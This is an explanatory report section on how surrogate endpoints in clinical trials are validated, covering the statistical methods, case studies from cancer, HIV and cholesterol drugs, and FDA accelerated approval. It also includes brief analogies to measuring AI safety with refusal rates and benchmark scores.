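In the interferon trial, PE was 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Buyse and Molenberghs calculated that ten times as many patients with the same pattern of results would have narrowed the interval to between 0.22 and 0.75. That interval would be narrow enough to call the surrogate incomplete, but obtaining it would require following 1,900 patients to the true endpoint. They also identified a more basic problem, which is that a trial must estimate β precisely before it can estimate PE precisely, and researchers who can do that no longer need a surrogate.

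PE is not a true proportion because it can fall below 0 or above 1. This happens when the remaining effect is larger than the total effect or has the opposite sign. Suppose a drug prevents three deaths per 100 patients through the surrogate and causes one through a side effect. The total effect is −2 deaths and the remaining effect is +1, so PE is (−2 − 1) / −2 = 1.5. If the side effect causes four deaths instead, the total effect is +1, the remaining effect is +4, and PE is −3. Molenberghs reports similar values from real data, with a PE of 1.34 for progression-free survival in ovarian cancer and −0.94 for a symptom scale in a schizophrenia study.

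### Comparing like with like

Prentice and Freedman both relied on comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate value. Random assignment does not make these patients comparable, because the treatment affects each patient's surrogate value. The comparison can therefore be badly wrong.

| Patients in each arm | Pressure on placebo | Pressure on the drug | Stroke risk on placebo | Stroke risk on the drug |
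|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 robust | Low | Low | 5% | 5% |
| 100 frail | High | Low | 20% | 15% |

This drug works only by lowering blood pressure, and it reduces the overall stroke risk from 12.5% to 10%. Among patients with low pressure, those on placebo are all robust and have a 5% risk, while half of those on the drug are frail and their average risk is 10%. At the same blood pressure, the drug therefore appears to double the stroke risk. The independence condition fails and PE comes out at 300%, even though the drug's entire effect is through blood pressure.

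The confounder is frailty, which affects both blood pressure and strokes. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes the general objection that the model behind Prentice's conditions leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, and that selecting patients by their surrogate value is not equivalent to setting that value in an experiment.

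Frangakis and Rubin (2002) proposed a different grouping in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*. Every patient has two potential surrogate values, one with the treatment and one without it, and a principal stratum is a group of patients who share the same pair. In the invented trial, the robust patients form one stratum (low either way) and the frail patients form another (high without the drug, low with it). The drug can't move anyone between strata, just as it can't change anyone's age, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a stratum measures a causal effect. Here the drug has no effect on strokes in the robust stratum and lowers the risk by 5 percentage points in the frail one.

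One of Frangakis and Rubin's requirements for a good surrogate is that the treatment can affect the true endpoint only in patients whose surrogate it affects. The review *Informed decision‐making* calls this causal necessity. In *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, Gilbert and Hudgens turned the idea into a measure of how well a treatment's causal effects on a biomarker predict its causal effects on the clinical outcome.

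Nobody can observe both potential values of the surrogate in one patient. A doctor who sees low blood pressure in a patient on the drug doesn't know what it would have been on placebo, so researchers have to estimate the strata using assumptions. AI developers, by contrast, can send the same request to the old and new versions of a model, record both answers, and list exactly which requests the change affects. They still can't observe both outcomes, because a user who receives one answer acts only on that answer.

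Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, questioned how much the method helps researchers estimate the causal effects they want to know. Another causal approach divides the treatment's total effect into two parts. T(z, s) is the outcome under treatment z with the surrogate set to s, and S(1) and S(0) are the surrogate's values with and without treatment.

- Direct effect: the average of T(1, S(0)) − T(0, S(0)). The patient receives the treatment, but the surrogate stays at its untreated value.
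- Indirect effect: the average of T(1, S(1)) − T(1, S(0)). The surrogate now moves to its treated value.

In the invented trial, the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect is a reduction of 2.5 percentage points, which correctly describes the drug. But to estimate these effects from real data, researchers must measure every important common cause of the surrogate and the outcome. A trial randomises the treatment but not blood pressure, so patients with different pressures may also differ in frailty.

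### The surrogate paradox without a side effect

A surrogate can carry a treatment's whole effect and still mislead about whether the treatment helps or harms. In the heart and cancer trials described earlier, the most likely reason for extra deaths was usually a harmful effect that bypassed the surrogate. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, identifies two other ways the surrogate paradox can arise: the surrogate and the outcome may share a cause, or the patients whose surrogate the treatment improves may not be the ones who benefit from a better surrogate.

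The mismatch is enough on its own. Take 100 patients, and suppose that the treatment affects their survival only by changing the surrogate.

| Patients | Surrogate without treatment | Surrogate with treatment | Effect of a high value on survival | Effect of the treatment on survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Low | High | −1 year | −1 year |
| 40 | High | Low | +5 years | −5 years |
| **All 100** | **40% high** | **60% high** | **+1.4 years on average** | **−2.6 years on average** |

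The treatment raises the share of patients with a high value by 20 percentage points, and a high value adds (60 × −1 + 40 × 5) / 100 = 1.4 years on average. Multiplying the two averages gives an expected gain of 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28 years per patient. But the treatment gives high values to the 60 patients they harm and takes them away from the 40 they help, so the real effect is (60 × −1 + 40 × −5) / 100 = −2.6 years per patient.

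Doctors would see no sign of harm in the early evidence. Suppose every patient would live 10 years if their surrogate value were low. Before the treatment exists, patients with high values live 15 years and the others live 10, so the individual-level association between the surrogate and survival is strong. A short trial then finds that the treatment raises the surrogate. Only a trial that follows patients until they die would find that treated patients live 9.4 years on average and untreated patients live 12.

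The independence condition fails here, since patients with a high surrogate value live 9 years with the treatment and 15 without it. But researchers can check this only in the long trial, which reveals the harm anyway. The causal criteria are met despite the harm. The direct effect is zero, and causal necessity holds because no patient's survival changes unless the surrogate changes.

The surrogate paradox cannot occur if a higher surrogate value never harms any patient, the treatment never lowers any patient's surrogate value, and the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. No trial can verify these conditions, because they concern every individual patient. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that can be tested because they involve only observed data.

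Refusal rates can mislead in the same way, even if every refusal does some good. Suppose new training makes a model refuse 60 mildly harmful requests that it used to answer, and answer 40 dangerous ones that it used to refuse. Its refusal rate on these 100 requests rises from 40% to 60%. If refusing a mild request prevents one unit of harm and refusing a dangerous one prevents five, the change prevents 60 units of harm but allows 200.

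### From one trial to many

To help predict the size of a treatment's effect, Buyse and Molenberghs proposed in 1998 replacing PE with two quantities. One is the association between the surrogate and the true endpoint among patients on the same treatment. The other is the relative effect, β/α, where α is the treatment's effect on the surrogate. In the interferon trial, the association was strong and reasonably precise, with an odds ratio of 18.5 (confidence interval 8.9 to 38.8). The relative effect was 0.94, so interferon affected both endpoints almost equally, but the confidence interval was wide, from 0.20 to 3.15.

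More patients would narrow that interval but would not show whether the ratio holds for the next drug. Molenberghs compares the relative effect to a regression line that passes through the origin and a single data point. Researchers need more trials to test whether the relationship holds across them, because each trial supplies only one point.

Daniels and Hughes developed this trial-level approach in 1997, and Buyse, Molenberghs and others extended it in 2000. It is now the best-known method of validation, according to Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*. In its simplest form, it has two steps. Researchers first estimate, for each trial i, the treatment's effect on the surrogate (αᵢ) and on the true endpoint (βᵢ). They then fit a line across the trials:

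βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁αᵢ + error

Trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line explains. A value of 1 means the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the true endpoint exactly, and 0 means the line doesn't help predict it at all.

The method avoids several of the earlier problems. Trials that found no effect are useful because they show whether the line passes near zero. Each αᵢ and βᵢ is a difference between whole randomised groups, so the method doesn't require comparing patients selected by their surrogate values. The line is still only an association, because the drugs' relative effects on blood pressure aren't randomly assigned.

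Here are six invented trials of blood pressure drugs, with two possible sets of results for strokes.

| Trial | Fall in systolic pressure (mm Hg) | Strokes prevented per 1,000 patients, case 1 | Strokes prevented per 1,000 patients, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| D | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| E | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| F | 12 | 24 | 26 |

The best-fitting line is the same in both cases: strokes prevented = −2 + 2 × the fall in pressure. But the trials lie twice as far from the line in case 2, so R-squared is 0.91 in case 1 and 0.71 in case 2. For a new drug that lowers pressure by 8 mm Hg, the line predicts 14 fewer strokes per 1,000 patients. The 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain a new trial's result, runs from 6 to 22 in case 1. In case 2 it runs from −2 to 30, so the drug might cause strokes.

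Burzykowski and Buyse introduced the surrogate threshold effect in 2006, which turns this uncertainty into a practical rule. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a significant effect on the true endpoint. On the graph, it is the point where the lower edge of the prediction interval rises above zero. The threshold is about 5 mm Hg in case 1 and 9 mm Hg in case 2. A developer whose drug lowers pressure by 8 mm Hg could claim a predicted benefit in case 1 but not in case 2.

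These calculations treat every trial's result as exact. In practice the estimates of both effects contain random error, which makes a surrogate look worse than it is. In Schultzberg's illustration, the true R-squared is 0.6 but the observed value, uncorrected for noise, is 0.24.

Molenberghs separates three sources of uncertainty in a prediction: error in the new drug's measured effect on the surrogate, error in the fitted line, and the scatter of true effects around that line. A larger new trial reduces the first and a larger set of past trials reduces the second, but neither reduces the scatter. If the scatter is wide enough, no amount of data will lower the threshold to an effect that a drug could realistically achieve.

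A small number of trials can also make a surrogate look better than it is. Molenberghs and colleagues had five schizophrenia trials and warned that a regression on five points might give an overly optimistic R-squared. When they split the data by the 176 treating doctors instead, R-squared was consistently lower, though many of them had too few patients for reliable estimates. The same warning applies to the six invented trials above.

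### How the two levels come apart

Individual-level association does not guarantee trial-level association, as the Normal Hematocrit trial showed. Haematocrit is the share of the blood made up of red cells, and it is low in patients with kidney failure. The trial, described in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012), compared a high and a standard dose of Epogen, a drug that raises haematocrit, in 1,233 such patients. In both groups, patients with higher haematocrit died less often, and across the trial each additional 10 percentage points was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. Yet the high dose raised haematocrit and also increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, partly because it promoted blood clots.

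Buyse and colleagues explain that whether a side effect ruins trial-level association depends on how the side effect varies between treatments. If every drug in a class causes three extra deaths per 1,000 patients, the drugs that improve the surrogate most still save the most lives. The line relating survival benefit to improvement in the surrogate is lower, but its slope is the same. But if toxicity rises in proportion to the benefit, a larger improvement in the surrogate may bring no gain in survival.

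Even without side effects, a surrogate can meet all of Prentice's conditions in every trial and have no predictive value across trials, as Schultzberg proved. Suppose that a high value of the surrogate lengthens life in half of the trials and shortens it equally in the other half, because the trials enrolled different kinds of patients. Within each trial, the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on survival. But someone who knows only that a new treatment raises the surrogate can't tell whether it will help or harm patients.

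Schultzberg also proved that trial-level association can be perfect when Prentice's conditions fail in every trial. A surrogate can work at the trial level even if it is weak at the individual level. For example, if a blood test varies greatly from day to day, one reading gives almost no information about a patient's risk. But averaging over 5,000 patients largely cancels out the variation, and the drugs that lower the average most may well be the ones that prevent the most deaths. This is encouraging for AI, because developers can rarely measure a score and harm on the same unit.

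### Why a result belongs to an intervention class

A trial-level result supports a prediction only if the new treatment follows the same regression line as the old ones. Schultzberg states this as a formal assumption, that past and future interventions are random draws from the same population, and calls it the strongest assumption in his paper. The regression can't test this assumption for a treatment whose effect on the true endpoint hasn't been measured yet.

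Fleming and Powers list the differences that can make the assumption false. Two treatments may differ in how strongly or how long they act on the pathway that the surrogate measures. For example, reteplase and alteplase both dissolve the clots that cause heart attacks. In one trial, reteplase had restored normal blood flow in 51% of patients an hour after treatment, and alteplase in 37%. But in a later trial of 15,000 patients, 30-day mortality was slightly higher with reteplase (7.43%) than with alteplase (7.22%). A second look at the earlier trial showed that reteplase had been slower to start working, with normal flow in 27% of patients after half an hour, compared with 39% on alteplase.

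Treatments may also act on pathways that the surrogate doesn't measure. In a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines, the vaccine that produced higher levels of two leading antibodies prevented 58% of cases, while the other prevented 85%. The more effective vaccine contained additional components, which probably provoked immune responses that neither antibody measurement could detect.

Finally, treatments differ in their side effects. Fleming and Powers describe torcetrapib as a failed attempt at "bridging", in which developers used evidence from statins to justify relying on cholesterol as a surrogate for a new type of drug.

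The remedy is to validate the surrogate separately for each class of treatment, which takes a great deal of data. When an FDA advisory committee considered blood pressure as a surrogate in 2005, it saw separate analyses for diuretics, beta blockers and three other classes, from randomised trials with about 500,000 patients in total. The strength of the surrogate also depended on the true endpoint. Effects on blood pressure predicted effects on stroke very well, effects on heart attacks and deaths less well, and effects on heart failure poorly.

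An AI developer would have to decide whether new training, an output filter and a rewritten instruction to the model belong to one class. All three can raise a refusal rate, but by different means. A broad class would give the developer more changes to plot but make it easy to repeat the torcetrapib mistake, while a narrow one might leave only five or six points, too few for a reliable line. The developer would also have to define the class before seeing the results, because otherwise it could redraw the boundaries until R-squared looked good.

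## Evidence pooled across trials: how well surrogates predict

For some diseases, a dozen or more trials have measured both the surrogate and the true endpoint. The trial-level associations between treatments' effects on the two endpoints range from strong to nonexistent. Most papers report the association as a correlation, r, whose square is the trial-level R-squared. Many reviewers use cut-offs from a German agency that assesses treatments. The agency counts an r of at least 0.85 as high (an R-squared of 0.72) and an r of 0.7 or less as low (0.49).

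### Colon cancer: a surrogate that predicts well

After surgeons remove a colon tumour, many patients have chemotherapy to kill any cancer cells left behind. Trials of this chemotherapy traditionally compared how many patients were alive after five years. Trials that instead measure disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, can report a result after three years.

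Sargent, Wieand and colleagues (2005), in *Disease-free survival versus overall survival as a primary end point*, tested whether disease-free survival could replace overall survival, using individual records of 20,898 patients from 18 randomised trials. The hazard ratios for the two endpoints had a correlation of 0.92 (an R-squared of about 0.85). In 23 of 25 comparisons, both endpoints led to the same conclusion about whether the treatment worked. They warned, however, that a marginal gain in disease-free survival might not become a significant gain in overall survival.

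The course of the disease explains much of this success. Four in five recurrences happened within three years, and 91% of the patients whose cancer had returned by then died before the fifth year. Few treatments could therefore prevent recurrences without also preventing deaths. Disease-free survival also counts deaths as events, so the two measures are partly correlated by definition.

Even this validation can go out of date. It covered chemotherapy based on one drug, fluorouracil, at a time when patients typically lived for a year after a recurrence. Newer treatments had since extended that survival to about two years, which could weaken the link between recurrence and death within five years, so de Gramont, Hubbard and colleagues re-examined the same data. *Two or three year disease-free survival (DFS) as a primary end-point* drew on another six trials with 12,676 patients, some of whom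 took the newer drugs oxaliplatin and irinotecan.

Disease-free or relapse-free survival has also predicted overall survival well after surgery for stomach cancer, melanoma and one type of breast cancer, according to Buyse and colleagues.

### HIV: from CD4 counts to viral load

In the AIDS trials that Fleming and DeMets reviewed, the CD4 count predicted clinical outcomes little better than chance. *Concorde* (1994), a trial in Britain, Ireland and France, did the most to damage confidence in it. The drug zidovudine had reduced deaths in people with advanced disease, and doctors hoped that starting it earlier would help more. The investigators randomly assigned 877 people with HIV but no symptoms to start zidovudine immediately, and 872 to take a placebo until they became ill or, under a later amendment, until their CD4 counts stayed low.

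Immediate zidovudine treatment raised the CD4 count. After three months the median had risen by 20 cells per microlitre in the immediate group and fallen by 9 in the deferred group, and a gap of about 30 cells lasted at least three years. But 176 people in the immediate group developed AIDS or died, compared with 171 in the deferred group. Deaths alone numbered 96 in the immediate group and 76 in the deferred group, a difference that chance could explain. The investigators noted that if they had used falls in the CD4 count as the main endpoint, they might have stopped the trial early with a false positive result. They suggested that zidovudine might push poorly functioning CD4 cells into the blood, or that the rise was too small and brief to help.

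In a US trial that followed 1,637 people for a median of almost five years, immediate zidovudine also slowed the loss of CD4 cells without significantly delaying AIDS or death.

*CD4 cell count as a surrogate endpoint in HIV clinical trials* (1998) pooled 15 trials with 24 treatment comparisons. The change in CD4 count after six months explained 16% of the treatments' effect on AIDS or death (95% confidence interval 7% to 26%) and 10% of the effect on death alone. Still, treatments with larger effects on the count tended to have larger effects on AIDS and death. If one treatment raised the count by at least 30 or 40 cells more than another, it very probably also delayed AIDS or death. In Concorde, which was not among these trials, the groups' counts differed by 34 cells after 24 weeks. The rule would therefore have given some reason to expect a benefit, but none appeared.

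Early trial data were less decisive about viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, than its current reputation as the standard example of a successful surrogate suggests. Researchers pooled 16 trials of zidovudine and related drugs, with 13,045 participants, of whom 3,146 had both viral load and CD4 count measured after 24 weeks. A tenfold fall in a patient's viral load was associated with a 51% lower rate of AIDS or death, and a one-third rise in CD4 count was associated with a 20% lower rate. Across the trials, treatments that reduced viral load more also delayed AIDS and death more. However, viral load no longer added significantly to the prediction once the researchers included CD4 count in the same analysis. They judged both markers imperfect because two comparisons that showed similar effects on the markers could show different effects on patients.

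Regulators accepted the two markers together anyway. According to aidsmap's *CD4 cell count and viral load accurately predict risk of disease progression*, companies no longer had to show that a drug prevented AIDS and deaths, and regulators approved nevirapine, efavirenz, abacavir, nelfinavir and lopinavir on viral load and CD4 count alone. aidsmap reports that when researchers later checked this decision in patients receiving ordinary care, people with the same viral load and CD4 count had similar rates of AIDS and death whether they took these newer drugs or older ones already shown to improve clinical outcomes. The comparison was not randomised, and it matched patients on values measured after treatment began, so it has the same weakness as Prentice's independence check. The result is still reassuring, because nevirapine and efavirenz work by a different mechanism from any of the proven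 drugs.

### LDL cholesterol: how far a validation extends

Among statins, the benefit grows with the fall in LDL cholesterol, so a statin that lowers LDL twice as far should prevent nearly twice as many cardiovascular events. Researchers use trial-level analysis to look for this kind of proportional relationship, which lets doctors predict the size of the benefit as well as its direction.

LDL has a mixed record as a surrogate for drugs other than statins, as already seen with fibrates and the CETP drugs, so the developer of a new type of drug can't assume that the statin estimate applies.

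### Progression-free survival

Many trials of advanced cancer use progression-free survival, the surrogate that misled in BELLINI. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank that wants faster drug development, describes this measure as highly predictive of survival in advanced colorectal cancer but of little validity in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on progression-free survival and later withdrew the approval.

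Evidence on a related measure supports the second half of that claim. *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Walia, Haslam and Prasad, 2022) lists an analysis of 13 trials in advanced breast cancer that examined the clinical benefit rate, roughly the share of patients whose tumours shrink or stop growing for a sustained period. Effects on this rate predicted effects on progression-free survival fairly well (r = 0.72) but had almost no relationship with effects on overall survival (r = 0.10).

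The record in colorectal cancer is better but less impressive than the think tank suggests. In 2015, researchers pooled trials in advanced disease and tested progression-free survival, time to progression and tumour response as surrogates. Average R-squared values ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, and the researchers concluded that none of the three met the usual standard for a strong surrogate. For progression-free survival, the surrogate threshold effect was a hazard ratio of 0.8, so a drug would have to cut the rate of progression or death by at least 20% before anyone could predict longer survival. The researchers also warned that earlier, more favourable results might not apply to other classes of drug or to later rounds of treatment.

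The time between progression and death probably explains much of the difference between cancers. If patients die soon after their tumours grow, a drug that delays growth will usually delay death. Many people with advanced breast cancer live for years after progression and receive several more drugs, which can mask the first drug's effect on survival. Patients in the control group may also switch to the new drug once their cancer grows. The trial then understates how much the drug lengthens life, which makes the surrogate seem less predictive than it is.

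The table gives more of the trial-level results that Walia and colleagues collected, with the colon cancer result for comparison.

| Surrogate for overall survival | Disease and treatment | Trials | r | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival | Colon cancer, chemotherapy after surgery | 18 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Event-free survival | Acute myeloid leukaemia, intensive chemotherapy | 8 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
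| Progression-free survival | Advanced lung cancer, immunotherapy | 13 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Progression-free survival | Four cancers including lung, immunotherapy | 14 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Disappearance of the tumour | Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | 12 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Progression-free survival | Advanced lung cancer, mostly targeted drugs and chemotherapy | 14 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Progression-free survival | Advanced melanoma, several drug types | 13 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

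Progression-free survival appears four times, with R-squared values between 0.07 and 0.69. Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020) therefore argue in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* that researchers must validate the surrogate for each disease and each intervention.

Surrogates often predict each other better than they predict overall survival. In the 14 lung cancer trials with an r of 0.28, effects on tumour shrinkage correlated at 0.94 with effects on progression-free survival but only 0.30 with effects on overall survival. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* (Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues, 2020) found the same tendency in 63 studies of 20 types of cancer. Similarly, a developer who shows that a new safety benchmark agrees closely with an older one has shown that two surrogates are correlated,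 which is no evidence about harm.

### Surveys of the validation studies

In *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology*, Prasad, Kim and colleagues (2015) looked for every trial-level meta-analysis that compared a cancer surrogate with survival. They found 36 articles reporting 65 correlations, of which 34 were low, 16 medium and 15 high. Only five articles had tried to include unpublished trials, and those five covered just 352 of 684 eligible trials. If companies are slower to publish disappointing results, the missing trials could change the correlations in either direction.

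Surrogates did no better in the FDA's own analyses. Walia and colleagues found 15 that the agency's staff had published by mid-2022, all since 2014. Only one, the leukaemia analysis in the table, found a strong correlation with overall survival. Five of the others measured only whether individual patients with better surrogate values lived longer, so they could not have established a trial-level association, and one in ten is the fairer figure. Walia and colleagues also write that progression-free survival had a weak or non-existent correlation with survival in every trial-level analysis, but their own table includes the lung cancer result of 0.83, which they rate as medium.

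Drug approvals do not depend on a high correlation. *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points* examined 55 cancer approvals that the FDA had based on surrogates. Thirty were ordinary approvals, which are supposed to require a validated surrogate. Researchers had published trial-level analyses for 15 of those 30 and found a high correlation for three.

Prasad, a cancer doctor and prominent critic of surrogates, co-wrote all three surveys. A separate group has since examined diseases other than cancer and reached a similar result. In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), Joshua Wallach of Emory University and colleagues took 37 surrogates from the FDA's public table and searched for meta-analyses of trials linking each to a clinical outcome. They found none for 22 of the 37. The other 15 had 54 meta-analyses,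 which covered 109 pairings of a surrogate with an outcome. Fifty-nine pairings had a correlation or R-squared, and only ten of those had at least one high value. The FDA accepts nearly 80% of the surrogates with no meta-analysis for ordinary approval, according to FDAnews' *Biomarkers Supporting Drug Approvals Lack Strong Supporting Data, Study Says*.

Some well-supported surrogates get less use than weak ones. In kidney disease, a treatment's effect on how fast patients' filtration rate declines predicts its effect on kidney failure very well across different populations and drugs. Yet the FDA has accepted this decline as a surrogate only in select studies or settings, according to Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance*, a summary of an expert meeting in October 2025. The summary contrasts this with the wide use of progression-free survival.

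### Two readings of the same record

Critics conclude that regulators rely on surrogates far more than the evidence supports. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, argue that the use of surrogates often exceeds even regulators' own guidance. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that the FDA publish the strength of evidence for every surrogate in its table, review the list each year and retire those that fail.

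The Institute for Progress accepts most of this evidence and repeats the finding about the 22 untested surrogates, but concludes from it that good surrogates are very valuable and that governments have spent too little on finding out which ones are good. It cites a 2015 study of research spending, which found that blood cancers, where 92% of approvals relied on surrogates, attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours, where 53% did. The study also estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. These figures show that companies respond to shorter trials, but not that patients gain, since a worthless surrogate would shorten trials just as much.

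The safest conclusion is that surrogates vary widely in how well they predict outcomes, and that plausibility and popularity are poor guides to which ones will predict well. The claim that most surrogates are unvalidated combines surrogates that researchers tested and found weak with those that nobody has tested. The 22 surrogates without a meta-analysis belong to the second group, and some of them may be excellent. Testing doesn't always show that a surrogate predicts well, and about half of the correlations in the 2015 cancer survey were low. But low correlations can also come from small samples, noisy estimates or patients switching drugs, so they don't prove that a surrogate is useless.

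Both sides want more public money for validation because they expect companies to underfund it. The Institute for Progress describes validated surrogates as a public good, since a company that pays to validate one gives its competitors the same shortcut. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a company with a drug already on the market has little reason to fund a study that might discredit the surrogate that supported its approval. It recommends that the NIH and other agencies commission the meta-analyses and pay for large trials designed to test important surrogates. AI companies would face the same incentives if they tried to validate their own safety scores.

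The process would be slow even with ample funding. In 2013, researchers began seeking formal FDA recognition of bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. The project needed no new trials because doctors had measured bone density routinely for decades, but the researchers still had to gather data from many companies and studies. The FDA gave its approval on 19 December 2025, when only four other surrogates were going through the same programme.

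### How much data a validation takes

The colon cancer validation drew on 18 trials. HealthDay's *Adjuvant Chemotherapy Benefits Colon Cancer Patients* reports that 38% of the roughly 20,800 patients in those trials died during eight years of follow-up, which is about 7,900 deaths, or an average of about 440 per trial. Outside cancer, the meta-analyses that Wallach and colleagues found had a median of 18.5 trials and 90,056 patients.

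Correlations estimated from fewer trials are much less certain. A rough calculation that gives every comparison equal weight puts the true correlation for colon cancer between 0.82 and 0.96. The estimated correlation for leukaemia is slightly higher but comes from only eight trials, and the same calculation puts the true value between 0.65 and 0.99. The one surrogate that appeared strong in the FDA's analyses might therefore be weak.

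Each trial also needs enough events, because a trial with a very uncertain result adds little to a regression across trials. *Concorde* had more cases of AIDS or death than all the other published trials in early HIV infection combined, yet its 172 deaths were compatible with anything from a 7% reduction in the death rate to a 70% increase.

To match the colon cancer study, AI researchers would need around 20 separate changes to AI systems, each with a measured effect on a safety score and on harm, and several thousand harmful events in total. For common harms, AI systems may get enough use to produce that many events. If one conversation in 100,000 led to a fraud, 790 million conversations would lead to 7,900 frauds, but the company would have to learn about each one and trace it to the version of the system the fraudster used.

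## Accelerated approval: acting on a surrogate before it is validated

Validating a surrogate can take a dozen or more completed trials, and people with a fatal disease may die before the results arrive. Since 1992, US rules have therefore let the FDA approve some drugs on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company can start selling the drug at once but must normally run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug helps patients. Karas's *Redressing the Harm of Accelerated Approval* cites a description of this arrangement as a social compromise, in which promising drugs reach the market sooner in exchange for the company's commitment to complete the evidence.

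### From AIDS drugs to cancer drugs

In the late 1980s most people with AIDS died within a few years of diagnosis, and zidovudine was the only approved drug against HIV. Activists accused the FDA of letting patients die while it waited for complete evidence, and in October 1988 about a thousand of them blockaded its headquarters. The agency proposed accelerated approval in April 1992 and issued the final rule that December. The pathway first focused on HIV medicines and later expanded to other serious conditions such as cancer (Pharmacy Times, 2025).

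Congress wrote accelerated approval into law in 1997. In 2012 it told the FDA to consider how severe and how common a disease is and whether patients have other treatments. Cancer drugs now account for most accelerated approvals, because doctors can see within months whether a tumour has shrunk.

### How the pathway works

A drug qualifies for accelerated approval if it treats a serious or life-threatening condition and offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company must also show that the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, or an early clinical outcome, that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. The phrase comes from the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*.

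The law requires stronger evidence that a drug changes the surrogate than that changing the surrogate helps patients. The company must show the first with the usual "substantial evidence", which normally means well-controlled studies. For the second, the FDA may rely on population studies, knowledge of how the disease works, or the effects of related drugs. A cancer drug can therefore be approved on strong evidence that it shrinks tumours and weaker evidence that shrinking them prolongs life.

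By the day of approval, the FDA must set conditions for the confirmatory trial. These may include enrolment targets and a completion date. The drug's label has to mention the uncertainty about the drug's benefits. The company reports on the trial's progress about every 180 days, and the FDA publishes what the company reports.

If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA lifts the requirement and the drug has full approval, a step called conversion. The FDA may withdraw approval if the trial fails to verify the benefit, the company doesn't pursue the trial with due diligence, other evidence shows that the drug is not safe or effective, or the company promotes it misleadingly. Before withdrawing approval, the agency must explain its reasons, invite public comment, and offer the company a meeting and a written appeal. The company can also request an advisory committee hearing if no committee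 has considered the matter.

Confirmatory trials often finished late and sometimes never finished, which Al-Faruque (2025), in *Accelerated approval*, calls a major criticism of the programme. Congress responded in December 2022 with a law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it approves a drug. The law also revised the procedure for quick withdrawal. If the agency decides that no confirmatory trial is needed, it must publish its reasons. The same law created a council within the FDA to make its use of the pathway more consistent (FDA, *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*).

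To decide whether a confirmatory trial is underway, the FDA looks for a realistic completion date, good reason to expect that the company will meet it, and a trial that has begun to enrol patients, according to its January 2025 draft, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*. The statute allows the FDA to insist on an early start and to withdraw approval after a failed trial, but does not require it to do either.

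### Converted does not mean shown to help

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) provides the most informative count of what happened to these drugs. The study followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, where a use is one drug for one disease or group of patients. After more than five years, it recorded the FDA's decision and whether a confirmatory trial had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

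| The FDA's decision | Uses | Evidence from confirmatory trials | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted to full approval | 29 (63%) | Longer or better life | 20 (43%) |
| Withdrawn | 10 (22%) | No such benefit shown | 19 (41%) |
| Still open | 7 (15%) | No results yet | 7 (15%) |

The FDA converted 29 uses from accelerated to full approval, but only 20 had evidence that patients lived longer or better. At least nine drugs therefore received full approval for a use without that evidence.

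A confirmatory trial can itself measure a surrogate. Liu and colleagues examined all 48 conversions among drugs that entered the pathway between 2013 and 2023. Nineteen were based on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival, and seven on response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount), usually together with how long the response lasted. The FDA converted the remaining drug even though its confirmatory trial was negative. The standard may have loosened, since response rates supported 37% of conversions in 2021 to 2023 and none in 2013 to 2020, according to Advisory Board (2024).

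A second surrogate can add some information, because a drug that shrinks tumours and then delays their growth for two years has passed a harder test. But a trial that measures only surrogates can't detect the surrogate paradox. Venetoclax would have passed a confirmatory trial in myeloma that measured only progression-free survival, despite the excess of early deaths in BELLINI.

Many confirmatory trials also enrolled different patients from those for whom the FDA had first approved the drug. In 30 of the 48 conversions the approved use changed, often to an earlier stage of treatment. Once a drug is on sale for patients who have run out of options, few of them will risk being assigned to the control group, so companies find it easier to recruit people who are newly ill. But the trial then measures the drug's effect only in newly ill people, and doctors must assume that the result holds for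 the original patients too.

The 43% figure could understate or overstate the benefit. It includes seven uses that had no results yet, and 20 of the 39 with results, or about half, showed a benefit. Some of the other 19 drugs may also help patients, but their trials may have been too small to detect the benefit, or control patients may have masked it by taking the drug later. However, OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* notes that the researchers relied on published data about survival and quality of life, which could have made the benefits look larger than they were.

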